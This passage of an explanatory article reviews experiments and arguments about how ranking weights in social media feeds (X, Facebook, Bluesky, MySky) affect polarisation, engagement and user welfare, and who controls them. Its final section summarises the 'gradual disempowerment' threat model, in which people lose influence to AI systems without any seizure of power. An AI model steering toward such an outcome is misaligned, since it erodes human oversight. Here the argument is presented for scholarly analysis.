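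These experiments are less informative about weights when they also change other parts of the feed. Switching a user from a ranked feed to a newest-first feed removes the weights, but also the predictors and every post that retrieval found outside the accounts the user follows. Experiments that keep the same posts and change only their order are more informative.

### Ranking by what people say they want

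Milli and colleagues, who found that Twitter's ranker selected angrier political posts, also tried a ranking based on users' own ratings. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order. Many took part more than once, producing 1,730 sets of ratings in just over two weeks.

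Among the political tweets the ranker chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first lists, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. The ranked tweets also left people feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers usually vary, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

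For a third list, the researchers scored each tweet by whether the person said they wanted to see tweets like it. A yes scored 1, indifference 0 and a no −1. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the person's twenty or so tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this "stated preference" list contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and was less partisan and less hostile.

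Ranking by stated preference reduced partisanship and hostility almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained. Twitter's ranker had shown people more tweets from the other side than the newest-first list did (16% of political tweets against 11%), so ranking by stated preference could strengthen an echo chamber.

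A small change to the formula avoided this problem. Instead of breaking ties at random, the researchers favoured tweets without hostility to the other side. This amounts to adding a second term with a tiny weight, ε:

score = answer − ε × (1 if the tweet is hostile, 0 if not)

The extra term can never put a tweet the person rejected above one they wanted, but it decides many places because sorting twenty tweets into only three answers produces many ties. Suppose someone wants 6 of the 20 tweets, is indifferent to 9 and rejects 5. All 6 go into the list, and the tie-break fills the other 4 places with the least hostile of the 9. The new list satisfied people's stated preferences as well as the old one did, with much less divisive content and no stronger echo chamber.

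Both of these lists drew on the same twenty tweets as the original two, so this is good evidence that the scoring rule affects how angry a feed is, whatever tweets retrieval supplies. It is weaker evidence of what a company could achieve. The study used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them, as YouTube and Meta do with their surveys. The researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by Twitter's ranker, so polite tweets by opponents may have been scarce. Nobody scrolled through the new lists in the app, so the study can't show whether people would have used Twitter less. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Americans in general.

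### Switching a whole algorithm off and on

Academics and Meta together ran the largest early experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, Facebook and Instagram replaced some users' ranked feeds with newest-first feeds. These people used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in how they felt about the other party. Related experiments on Meta's platforms that reduced reshares, demoted like-minded sources or removed political adverts also found no effect on polarisation.

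*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that the experiment's analysis didn't account for the emergency changes Facebook made after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. The experiment therefore compared newest-first feeds partly with a temporarily altered ranker rather than Facebook's usual one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, raised the possibility that a ranked feed changes people in ways that last after they stop using it, in which case an experiment that only switches the algorithm off would find no effect. They recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023, when people could choose between a ranked and a newest-first feed, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the newest-first feed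 before the study and the rest had been using the ranked one.

| Outcome, compared with people who kept their old feed | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | no significant change |
| Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | no significant change | no significant change |

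Among people who had used the newest-first feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who moved were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

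The researchers found that X's ranker promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the ranker off. That would explain why the effect appeared in only one direction, and it may be why the Meta experiments found no effect. But the platforms, years and owners differed, so the X result doesn't prove that Facebook's ranker had once shifted opinions too.

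The people who showed the effect were also unusual, because they had not been using the ranked feed, X's default, while 76% of participants had. Only about 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time, so the feed's true effects may be somewhat larger than the measured ones. X has since replaced the ranker.

Although Twitter had published its weights only a few months earlier, this experiment shows little about them because the ranked feed introduced posts by strangers, predictions and weights together. Different weights on the same predictions might have produced a smaller shift or none. The lasting effect still matters for anyone testing weights, because the accounts a person follows supply many of the candidates for their feed. If an old set of weights has already shaped that list, an A/B test of better weights may show little change because the candidates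 still reflect the old ones.

### Moving one kind of post on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feed that X's own system produced. The extension used a large language model to identify posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between the parties, then changed where they appeared in the feed. The experiment involved 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign and lasted ten days, the first three of which served as a baseline. One part of the experiment reduced people's exposure to such posts and the other increased it, each with its own control group.

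The outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Less exposure made people about two points warmer and more exposure made them about two points colder, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. This result is compatible with the Meta study's, although an expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain thought it directly challenged them. Removing an entire ranker changes thousands of things about a feed, some of which may cancel out, while the extension moved one kind of post that the researchers had good reason to think would matter.

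Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adding a term to a live value model. X's retrieval chose the candidates, its network made the predictions, and its weights produced the original order. The researchers then moved hostile posts up or down, as X could do by giving them a bonus or a penalty, and the change had an effect within a week.

But the extension relied on a new label, and none of X's predicted actions represents partisan hostility. The experiment doesn't show whether cutting the reply weight would have the same effect, since that would also push down friendly questions. The extension worked more like YouTube's demotion of borderline videos. The experiment was also too short to show whether people's feelings stayed warmer or colder afterwards.

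### Five rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this method to three platforms in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They studied 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from the platform and passed them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add items. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankers or to an unchanged feed. Three of the rankers came from a competition among academics.

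The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party relative to one's own. It combined the thermometer ratings with how comfortable people were with having friends from the other party.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on the index, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
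| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged interesting to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

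Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by around 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change offsets about two and a half years of growth. The effect on each person is small, but a platform could apply such a ranker to all its users and keep using it.

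The first two rankers offer an unusually clean test of a single weight. Both used scores from the Perspective API, Google software that rates the tone of a text, and both can be written as

score = average positive rating − w × average negative rating

Uprank Bridging sets w to 0, and the version that also moves toxic posts down sets it to 1. Suppose a passionate post about a local hospital has a positive rating of 0.6 and a negative rating of 0.5, while a calmer one has 0.4 and 0.1. With w at 0, the passionate post ranks first, 0.6 to 0.4. With w at 1, the negative rating is subtracted in full, so the calmer post ranks first, 0.3 to 0.1.

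Only the second version, with the penalty, reduced polarisation significantly, but the difference between the two versions was within the range of chance. Even with more than 1,300 people in each group and months of data, the researchers couldn't tell a weight of 0 from a weight of 1 by its effect on people's attitudes. A company that changes a weight from 5 to 6 has little chance of detecting such an effect in an ordinary test.

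The most surprising result is that the rankers reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but increased it on X by 19. If X's own ranker had been maximizing time spent with its candidate posts, rearranging them should have lowered the total. X may have been optimizing for something else. The weights Twitter published in 2023 rewarded replies heavily and had no term for each second spent on a post, although X may have changed them by autumn 2024.

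Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. Most of this decline came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The ranker that moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down caused no significant decline. Users seem to have minded reordered posts less than added ones, though Stray and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

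The study had other limits. People's phones, where most social media use happens, still showed the usual feeds. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. The first survey had 16,823 responses and the last had 3,739, although people dropped out at similar rates from every group. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way.

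Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker, because less polarised users would share less divisive material and creators would adapt to the new incentives. It is plausible that creators would adapt, since BuzzFeed and several political parties said they had adapted to Facebook's 2018 weights, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test this.

### A Bluesky feed with its own formula

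On Bluesky, researchers can build the entire ranker themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises the results of an experiment in which Brady, a psychologist at the university's business school, and colleagues did so for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users.

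The supplement to Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, gives the third feed's formula. For posts on political and social issues, the researchers adjusted the engagement ranking with a weighted sum of the chance that a post was toxic, the chance that it was constructive, and whether its author was a "super poster". Super posters post more than five times in 24 hours, which puts them in the most active 1%. All other posts kept their engagement ranking.

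In an early pilot, the researchers used the number of likes as the measure of engagement and left out the rule on super posters:

score = log(likes) × (0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)) / (P(toxic) + P(constructive))

The weights for toxic and constructive posts, 0.965 and 1.02, are close, but the gap between them matters because they multiply the logarithm of a post's likes. A post that is certainly constructive and has 1,000 likes scores 6.91 × 1.02 = 7.05, and a post that is certainly toxic needs about 1,480 likes to match it. If the constructive post has 100 likes, the toxic one needs only 130. The penalty in likes therefore grows with a post's popularity, which is hard to guess from the weights alone.

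The pilot compared the top 250 posts under this formula with the 250 most-liked posts. The share of toxic posts fell from 4.3% among the most-liked posts to 2.8% under the formula, close to the 2.9% among Bluesky posts in general, and the share of constructive posts rose from 0.9% to 2.0%. These changes amount to only about 4 fewer toxic posts and 3 more constructive ones, so chance could explain much of the difference.

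The live experiment was much larger. Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article in Kellogg Insight, from the university's business school, puts the post-election rise in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% figure probably refers to outrage. People on the engagement feed also came to think that their own side disliked the other party more, but they didn't post, like or share differently.

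The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. Both feeds drew on popular posts similar to ones the person had engaged with before. Most of the difference therefore came from the scoring formula, so comparing these two feeds gives better evidence about weights than comparing either with the newest-first feed. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the formula, because the researchers also planned to split the diversified feed evenly between posts from inside and outside each person's network.

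The formula contained a term for toxicity, so some of the fall in toxic posts must be a direct result of that term. Kellogg Insight instead presents the fall as a side effect of penalizing super posters, and says that nobody had told the algorithm to moderate content. The published results don't separate the two effects. The distinction matters to platforms because they can penalize super posters without an opaque model.

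After the election, people on the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the new feed "did not lose people because they were bored". The study wasn't a good test of that claim because its instructions required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. The enjoyment ratings are more useful evidence, although they come from Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users over two months.

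### MySky and weights that users set

The researchers chose the new criteria in all of these experiments, whereas MySky, a feed on Bluesky, lets its users choose them. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, introduced MySky to a wider public in September 2026. It was previously called GreenEarth, which made people expect a feed about climate change. It already had more than 60,000 daily users when Stray announced the new name in August (*GreenEarth is now MySky*, 2026).

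A settings panel shows each stage of the ranking with a slider for each choice. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show the following settings:

| Stage | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Accounts the person follows | 30% |
| | Posts liked by those accounts | 20% |
| | Authors and topics the person has liked | 25% |
| | Popular posts | 25% |
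| | Time window | 7 days |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| | Constructive | 0.50 |
| | Politics | 1.0 |

Two more controls reduce repeated authors and topics. Raising one source's share lowers the shares of the others. Users can therefore change what retrieval fetches as well as how the value model ranks it.

The "engaging" score comes from a learned network that estimates how likely the person is to like, reply to or share a post. The "constructive" score builds on the same Google classifiers as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the constructive score rises with reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and falls with scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. It doesn't penalise disagreement as such.

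Suppose an angry post scores 0.8 for engaging and 0.2 for constructive, and a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.6. If MySky multiplies each score by its setting and adds the results, settings of 0.5 each put the thoughtful post first, by 0.55 to 0.50. The angry post ranks first once the engaging setting is more than a third larger than the constructive setting.

But as with X's weights, equal settings don't guarantee equal influence. If a user's candidates score from 0.02 to 0.10 on engaging and from 0.1 to 0.9 on constructive, the constructive score will determine nearly every comparison unless the software first puts the two on the same scale.

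MySky's "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows people which source a post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position, according to *MySky*, Stray's post on the website of AT Protocol, the technology Bluesky runs on. Few people outside a large platform have ever had this information about their own feeds. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) invites other developers to copy the code and models, which are open.

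Stray cites the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as evidence that feeds like MySky's reduce polarisation. The experiment only partly supports this, because the ranker that reduced polarisation sorted posts by tone. That is similar to MySky's constructive score, but MySky's default gives predicted engagement the same weight as that score. MySky's users also chose to try it, so comparing them with other Bluesky users wouldn't show the feed's effects. Randomly assigning users different starting positions for the sliders would show them, and MySky is better placed to run that experiment than outsiders are on X.

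The sliders' starting positions probably matter more than the option to move them. DiResta and Kramer write of the "tremendous power in default settings", and three quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's default feed. Anyone who never opens the panel gets weights that Stray's team set by hand, much as YouTube's engineers did in 2019.

Other developers are trying simpler controls. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built Pilot, a system that lets people adjust a Bluesky feed while they scroll, and their user study suggests it gave people a greater sense of agency. Attie is an AI app from Bluesky for customising feeds (The Next Web, March 2026). In October, Substack, a newsletter company with a social feed, added controls for seeing more or less video and favouring long articles (*You told us you wanted more control over your feed*, 2026). MySky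 plans to let people describe the feed they want in their own words, with a language model scoring each post against the description. That would be easier to use than sliders, but it would replace weights people can read with another model's scores.

Sliders are also a form of stated preference, so they may have the same drawback that Milli and colleagues found. Someone who turns down everything unpleasant may also see less from people they disagree with. However, users can judge the result directly, without relying on likes or watch time, because they know whether they were glad to read something. They have no comparison group, so if a feed feels calmer the day after someone moves a slider, they can't tell whether the reason is the slider or a quiet day in the news.

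## Arguments over whether setting weights is control

Someone who moves a slider on MySky and an engineer who changes a weight at X or Meta both change a formula without knowing how its inputs were produced. Researchers disagree about whether this is control. Some think being able to measure how a feed responds is enough. Others think the response is too unpredictable, or that companies measure the wrong things. They also disagree about who has whatever control there is.

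### Steering without understanding

A company can use A/B tests to get the results it wants from a feed without understanding how the predictors work, at least for the metrics it measures. It changes the weights, checks the results and changes them again, much as a hotel guest adjusts an unfamiliar shower.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give this idea a formal version. A firm's performative power is its ability to change what people do by changing its algorithm, and outsiders can measure it with very little knowledge of the firm's internal workings. *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out the definition. If z(u) is what person u does when the firm changes nothing, and z_f(u) is what they do after change f, then

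power = the largest average distance between z(u) and z_f(u) that any available change f can produce

Suppose a video company is considering three sets of weights, which would change people's daily viewing by an average of one, two and four minutes. Its power over viewing time is four minutes, the largest of these effects, and the calculation doesn't involve the neural network. Hardt and colleagues also propose estimating this power from sudden breaks in how a platform displays content. For example, two videos may have almost the same score, but one appears above the other and gets many more clicks. That gap is a minimum estimate of the platform's power, since the platform may have options with larger effects.

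But distance doesn't measure the direction of a change. If half the users watched four minutes more and the other half four minutes less, the average distance would be four minutes, but total viewing wouldn't change. A company can therefore have a lot of power over its users without being able to change their behavior in the way it wants.

Another argument for control is that the important decision is what to count. Stray, Halevy and colleagues write in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that the people who define a recommender's metrics have "considerable influence" over what it does. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper explains that companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. People can decide that a network should aim for session length rather than good survey answers without understanding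 how the network works. This argument is convincing for large choices, such as YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time. It is weaker for small ones, because raising a reply weight from 5 to 7 is also a decision about what counts, but staff can't predict its effect.

### Narayanan's case against control

Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that engineers have "very little" control over the effects of recommendation algorithms. One reason is that they have given up many of their controls. In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined a person's closeness to the poster with a weight for the type of post and favoured newer posts. Staff wrote the closeness formula by hand and decided how much more a photo should count than text. By 2018 a learned model had replaced most of this manual work. Staff could still set weights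 for likes and comments, but no longer for photos or videos.

Narayanan is not surprised that Facebook struggled to steer "a system of such extraordinary complexity using so few knobs". In 2020 the company cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 because viral posts were more likely to be harmful, but it kept a high weight on comments. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, because divisive posts reliably get comments. No public document shows whether it did.

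His other reason is the feedback loop between users and the algorithm. In a shorter article about Twitter's code, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he writes that scores in the ranking formula "aren't interpretable" because a post's reach depends on how the two respond to each other. In the long essay's simulation of this loop, lowering people's chance of seeing a post by 10% barely changed its reach, but lowering it by 20% cut the reach to about a tenth.

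Such jumps happen because spreading has a threshold: each round of sharing is larger than the last only if each person who sees a post leads, on average, to more than one other person seeing it. Suppose that average is 1.2. A 10% cut lowers it to 1.08, so the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.96, so the post dies out after reaching about 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 people for each person who saw it at the start. An engineer who doesn't know how close a post is to the threshold can't foresee the effect of a demotion.

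This is a serious problem for the person who wrote the post, but a smaller one for the company. Narayanan himself says that recommendation algorithms are imprecise about individuals and accurate in the aggregate. A company that changes a weight mostly cares about totals over millions of posts, where many of the surprises average out and an A/B test can measure the rest. His objection is stronger for effects that an A/B test misses. For example, publishers and political parties changed what they posted only after Facebook had applied its 2018 weights to everybody.

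Narayanan also thinks that Facebook's engineers chose to have little control because they wanted the system to be neutral between kinds of content and believed that the algorithm was the best guide to what people wanted. His own example suggests that they could have done more. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users and trained models to label posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The first model it used to demote the bad posts suppressed objectionable content as intended, but people opened the app less often, so the company chose to launch a weaker version.

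### Do the weighted behaviours measure value?

A company with perfect control over its metrics could still be aiming at the wrong ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares feeds to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who looks only at how much people eat can't tell which. The paper assumes that the platform wants only its users' happiness, so the problem it describes doesn't depend on greed.

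In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self simply moves on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and leaves if it has had enough. The probability that it still wants more after any post is q. Each post is worth v until the reflective self has had enough and nothing afterwards, and each costs W, the value of doing something else. If the person opens the app at all, these assumptions give the following averages:

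session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first part of the session length is the number of posts the person wants to see, and the second is the number they scroll through after that. With v = 2 and W = 1, a company could lengthen sessions in two very different ways:

| Feed | q | p | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
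| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More satisfying | 0.95 | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

An A/B test of session length would count both new feeds as large improvements, although the compulsive one removes most of the value. If p then rose to 0.92, session length would keep rising, but the value would fall to −1.5 and the reflective self would stop opening the app.

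The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do on any real platform. It also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are what the person really wants, which someone who enjoys a guilty pleasure might dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues still consider engagement useful for some content, which they compare to salad, because a platform can safely serve more of it when people consume more. They suggest that platforms use data other than engagement, even in small amounts, to learn which kind of content they are serving.

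Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this at Twitter, where Belli worked. They argue that staff have no good way to check whether a set of weights matches what they mean by value, and that the right weights change over time. For instance, once Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence that a person liked it.

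Their alternative starts from one action with a clear meaning, which they call an anchor. They chose "See less often", a response that people could give to Twitter's notifications about tweets, and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. Software then works out what the other actions imply. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications, of which half are unwanted, and people click "See less often" on 200. That is 4% of the 5,000 unwanted ones. If people replied to 1,000 of the tweets and clicked "See less often" on only 3 of those, then about 3/0.04 = 75 of the 1,000 were unwanted, and a reply indicates a 92.5% chance that the person valued the notification. (These figures are invented.)

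The real calculation had to allow for people being more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification. Without this adjustment, the model estimated a 32% chance that a person valued a notification they had clicked, below its starting estimate of 50%. With it, the estimate was 65%. The results therefore depend on the engineers' assumptions about how the actions are related.

The software also learned that long activity in the app indicated a 91% chance of value if the person had opened the notification from their phone's home screen, but only 64% if they were already in the app. A plain weighted sum of single actions can't represent this difference, because it adds the same amount for long activity in both cases. Engineers can get around the problem by predicting the combination as a separate action, as Twitter did in 2023 with clicks that led to a like or reply.

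Milli and colleagues checked whether the results made sense, but they deliberately didn't report engagement, and they didn't report whether users were happier. Their model put the chance of value after a reply at 93%, which looks doubtful in light of later research on angry replies. Someone who replies in anger and never clicks "See less often" would look like a satisfied user. A different anchor would have given "value" a different meaning, so people still have to decide what counts as value.

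### Building values into the signals

Stray and his 2022 co-authors, who included staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, accept that behaviour is only a proxy, but argue that companies can also use other signals. These include surveys and the judgements of paid raters, who can assess qualities that clicks don't reveal. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to score each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay relevant. A model can predict such judgements for every post, as YouTube's and Meta's models do with survey answers, and the prediction becomes a new term in the formula.

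They describe how a news service might make its recommendations more politically diverse. Raters judge whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several perspectives, and a model learns to predict their judgements. Engineers add the prediction to the ranker and test it on some users. If the change works, the company limits how far later changes may reduce diversity, so that another team doesn't undo the gain by accident. Staff keep surveying people to check that the model's measure of diversity still matches theirs.

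In *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a Tech Policy Press interview about a paper on such signals, a co-author who had worked at Facebook says many companies have found the same things, and calls them "basic physics of social media". If that is right, staff can foresee more than Narayanan says they can, because they can learn from what happened at other companies.

Better signals don't remove the gap between a measurement and its purpose. Stray and colleagues point out that the news service assumes its users see too little diversity and would become more tolerant if they saw more, and that the evidence for both assumptions is mixed. Measurements can also be unfair: if older people read more slowly, time spent on a post will overstate how satisfied they are. Asking users directly has side effects too. Milli's later experiment, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification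 of divisive content on social media*, found that ranking by people's stated wishes reduced angry posts but risked reinforcing echo chambers. Better signals do mean that companies aren't stuck with clicks and likes, but a company still has to be willing to lose some engagement.

### What no weights can do

New signals also help because, in a weighted sum, some posts can't rank first under any positive weights. As noted in the first section, a post can't rank above one that beats it on both likes and replies. But some posts can't rank first even though no other post beats them on every signal.

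In the first section's example, post A had a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.002 chance of a reply, and post B had 0.04 and 0.010. Add post C, with a 0.06 chance of a like and a 0.005 chance of a reply. C is more likely than A to get a reply and more likely than B to get a like, so it looks like a reasonable compromise. With a like weight of 1 and a reply weight of w, C beats A when

0.06 + 0.005w > 0.10 + 0.002w, which gives w > 13.3

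and C beats B when

0.06 + 0.005w > 0.04 + 0.010w, which gives w < 4

No weight is both above 13.3 and below 4, so C never comes first.

The reason can be seen on a graph of the three posts, with the chance of a like on one axis and the chance of a reply on the other. The point two thirds of the way along a straight line from A to B has a 0.06 chance of a like, the same as C, and a 0.0073 chance of a reply, which is higher than C's. Whatever the weights, that point's score is one third of A's score plus two thirds of B's. C scores less than this average, and at least one of A and B must score at least as much as the average, so C cannot come first. If C's chance of a reply were 0.008, C would lie above the line and would come first at any reply weight between 6.7 and 10.

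The same holds for any number of posts and predictions. A post can come first under some set of positive weights only if no mixture of the other candidates beats it on every prediction. Mathematicians call the set of all mixtures of the candidates their convex hull, and a weighted sum always puts a post from its outer edge first. C can still come second, for instance at a reply weight of 2, so the limit matters most when first place is important, as with a video that starts playing automatically.

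Engineers can put C first by changing something other than the weights:

- They can add a prediction. If people have a 60% chance of saying that C was worth their time and a 30% chance of saying so about A and B, then with a reply weight of 5, any weight above about 0.083 on that answer puts C first.
- They can use a multiplier. If C comes from a friend and the others come from strangers, X's discount of 0.75 puts C first at a reply weight of 5, by 0.085 to A's 0.0825.
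- They can change the formula. If the score is the chance of a like times the chance of a reply raised to the power w, C wins when w is between about 0.56 and 0.58.

If candidate posts are plotted by their predicted scores, staff who only adjust weights are choosing among the posts on the outer edge of the plot. If retrieval never fetched a post, or the network underestimated its chance of a reply, adjusting the weights would not reveal the mistake. Retraining the predictors moves all the points, so it can make a good set of weights obsolete.

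### Who holds the control there is

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines power as roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) argues that systems such as feeds let the people who design or deploy them exercise power over everyone else who uses them. He adds that the results are often unintended. Most of Narayanan's objections therefore don't defeat his argument, because a company can have power over people without steering them well.

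The effect on each person can also be small. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives the example of an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter's views by a fraction of a per cent. If that changed one vote in a thousand among 100 million voters, it would move 100,000 votes without putting much pressure on any one voter.

Staff choose the numbers, but owners decide what staff may give up to improve them. Zuckerberg's condition that a reform must not seriously reduce meaningful social interactions limited Facebook's options more than any single weight did. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues that X can have a right-wing slant without instructions from Musk. He says it is enough that the network has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Wiedemann gave this as an expert opinion, without measurements of the new ranker, before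 X published its 2026 weights. But a list of weights can't show the power he describes, which is an owner's power to leave a convenient result alone.

Regulators could take over some of these decisions. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of how platforms select content "invites government control over the free flow of information". This objection is strong against a law that sets weights, since a government that could lower the ranking of angry posts could also lower the ranking of its critics. It is much weaker against rules that make companies explain their weights, just as European law already makes them explain their main criteria.

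Users have some control through settings, but they are poor judges of how much. Stray and colleagues (2022) note that fake controls may make people more satisfied, while people may not notice large effects from real ones. Users can put pressure on a platform more reliably by leaving. In Hardt and colleagues' model, competition and alternatives outside the platform reduce a firm's power, and a monopoly has the most. Users also have power over each other. Lazar points out that a person or a bot has usually written the manipulative posts a feed spreads, so some of the blame placed on "the algorithm" belongs to other users.

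The remaining candidate for holding power is the software itself. By Lazar's test, the people who deploy a system hold the power if they effectively control it. If the system learns its own behaviour and works too fast and at too large a scale for them to control, then perhaps it holds power, though he doesn't suggest it is conscious. A hand-weighted sum of learned predictions falls somewhere between these cases. Taobao's agent is closer to the second, since it sets exponents for each shopper without human review, but staff still write its reward and can switch it off.

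Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions need their work and participation. As AI replaces people in more roles, both pressures weaken. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind those that don't, and the firms that gain use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Feeds are a small part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues mention that creators already cater to the "tastes" and quirks of recommendation algorithms, and expect creators to cater to AI audiences similarly as those audiences grow.

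Feeds fit part of this account, since staff review fewer settings as testing gets faster and publishers have changed their work to suit a formula. But companies still need people to open their feeds, and that pressure would weaken only if software also did much of the watching and buying. Today's feeds therefore can't confirm the later steps of the argument.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who notice, organise and resist. The history of feeds partly supports this objection. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction after complaints from inside and outside the company, although the cuts took about three years. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce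 each other and make resistance harder. No experiment on a feed can test that argument.

Lazar describes people gaining power over other people, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people in general will lose power to machines. They could agree on nearly everything that has happened so far. Lazar emphasises that a company's owners could order a change tomorrow, but Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that competition may make them unwilling to. In Hardt and colleagues' model, competition reduces a firm's power over its users, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account it pushes every firm to leave more decisions to whichever system gets the best metrics. Facebook faced a version of this choice about whether to follow the metrics when it weakened its "bad for the world" model.
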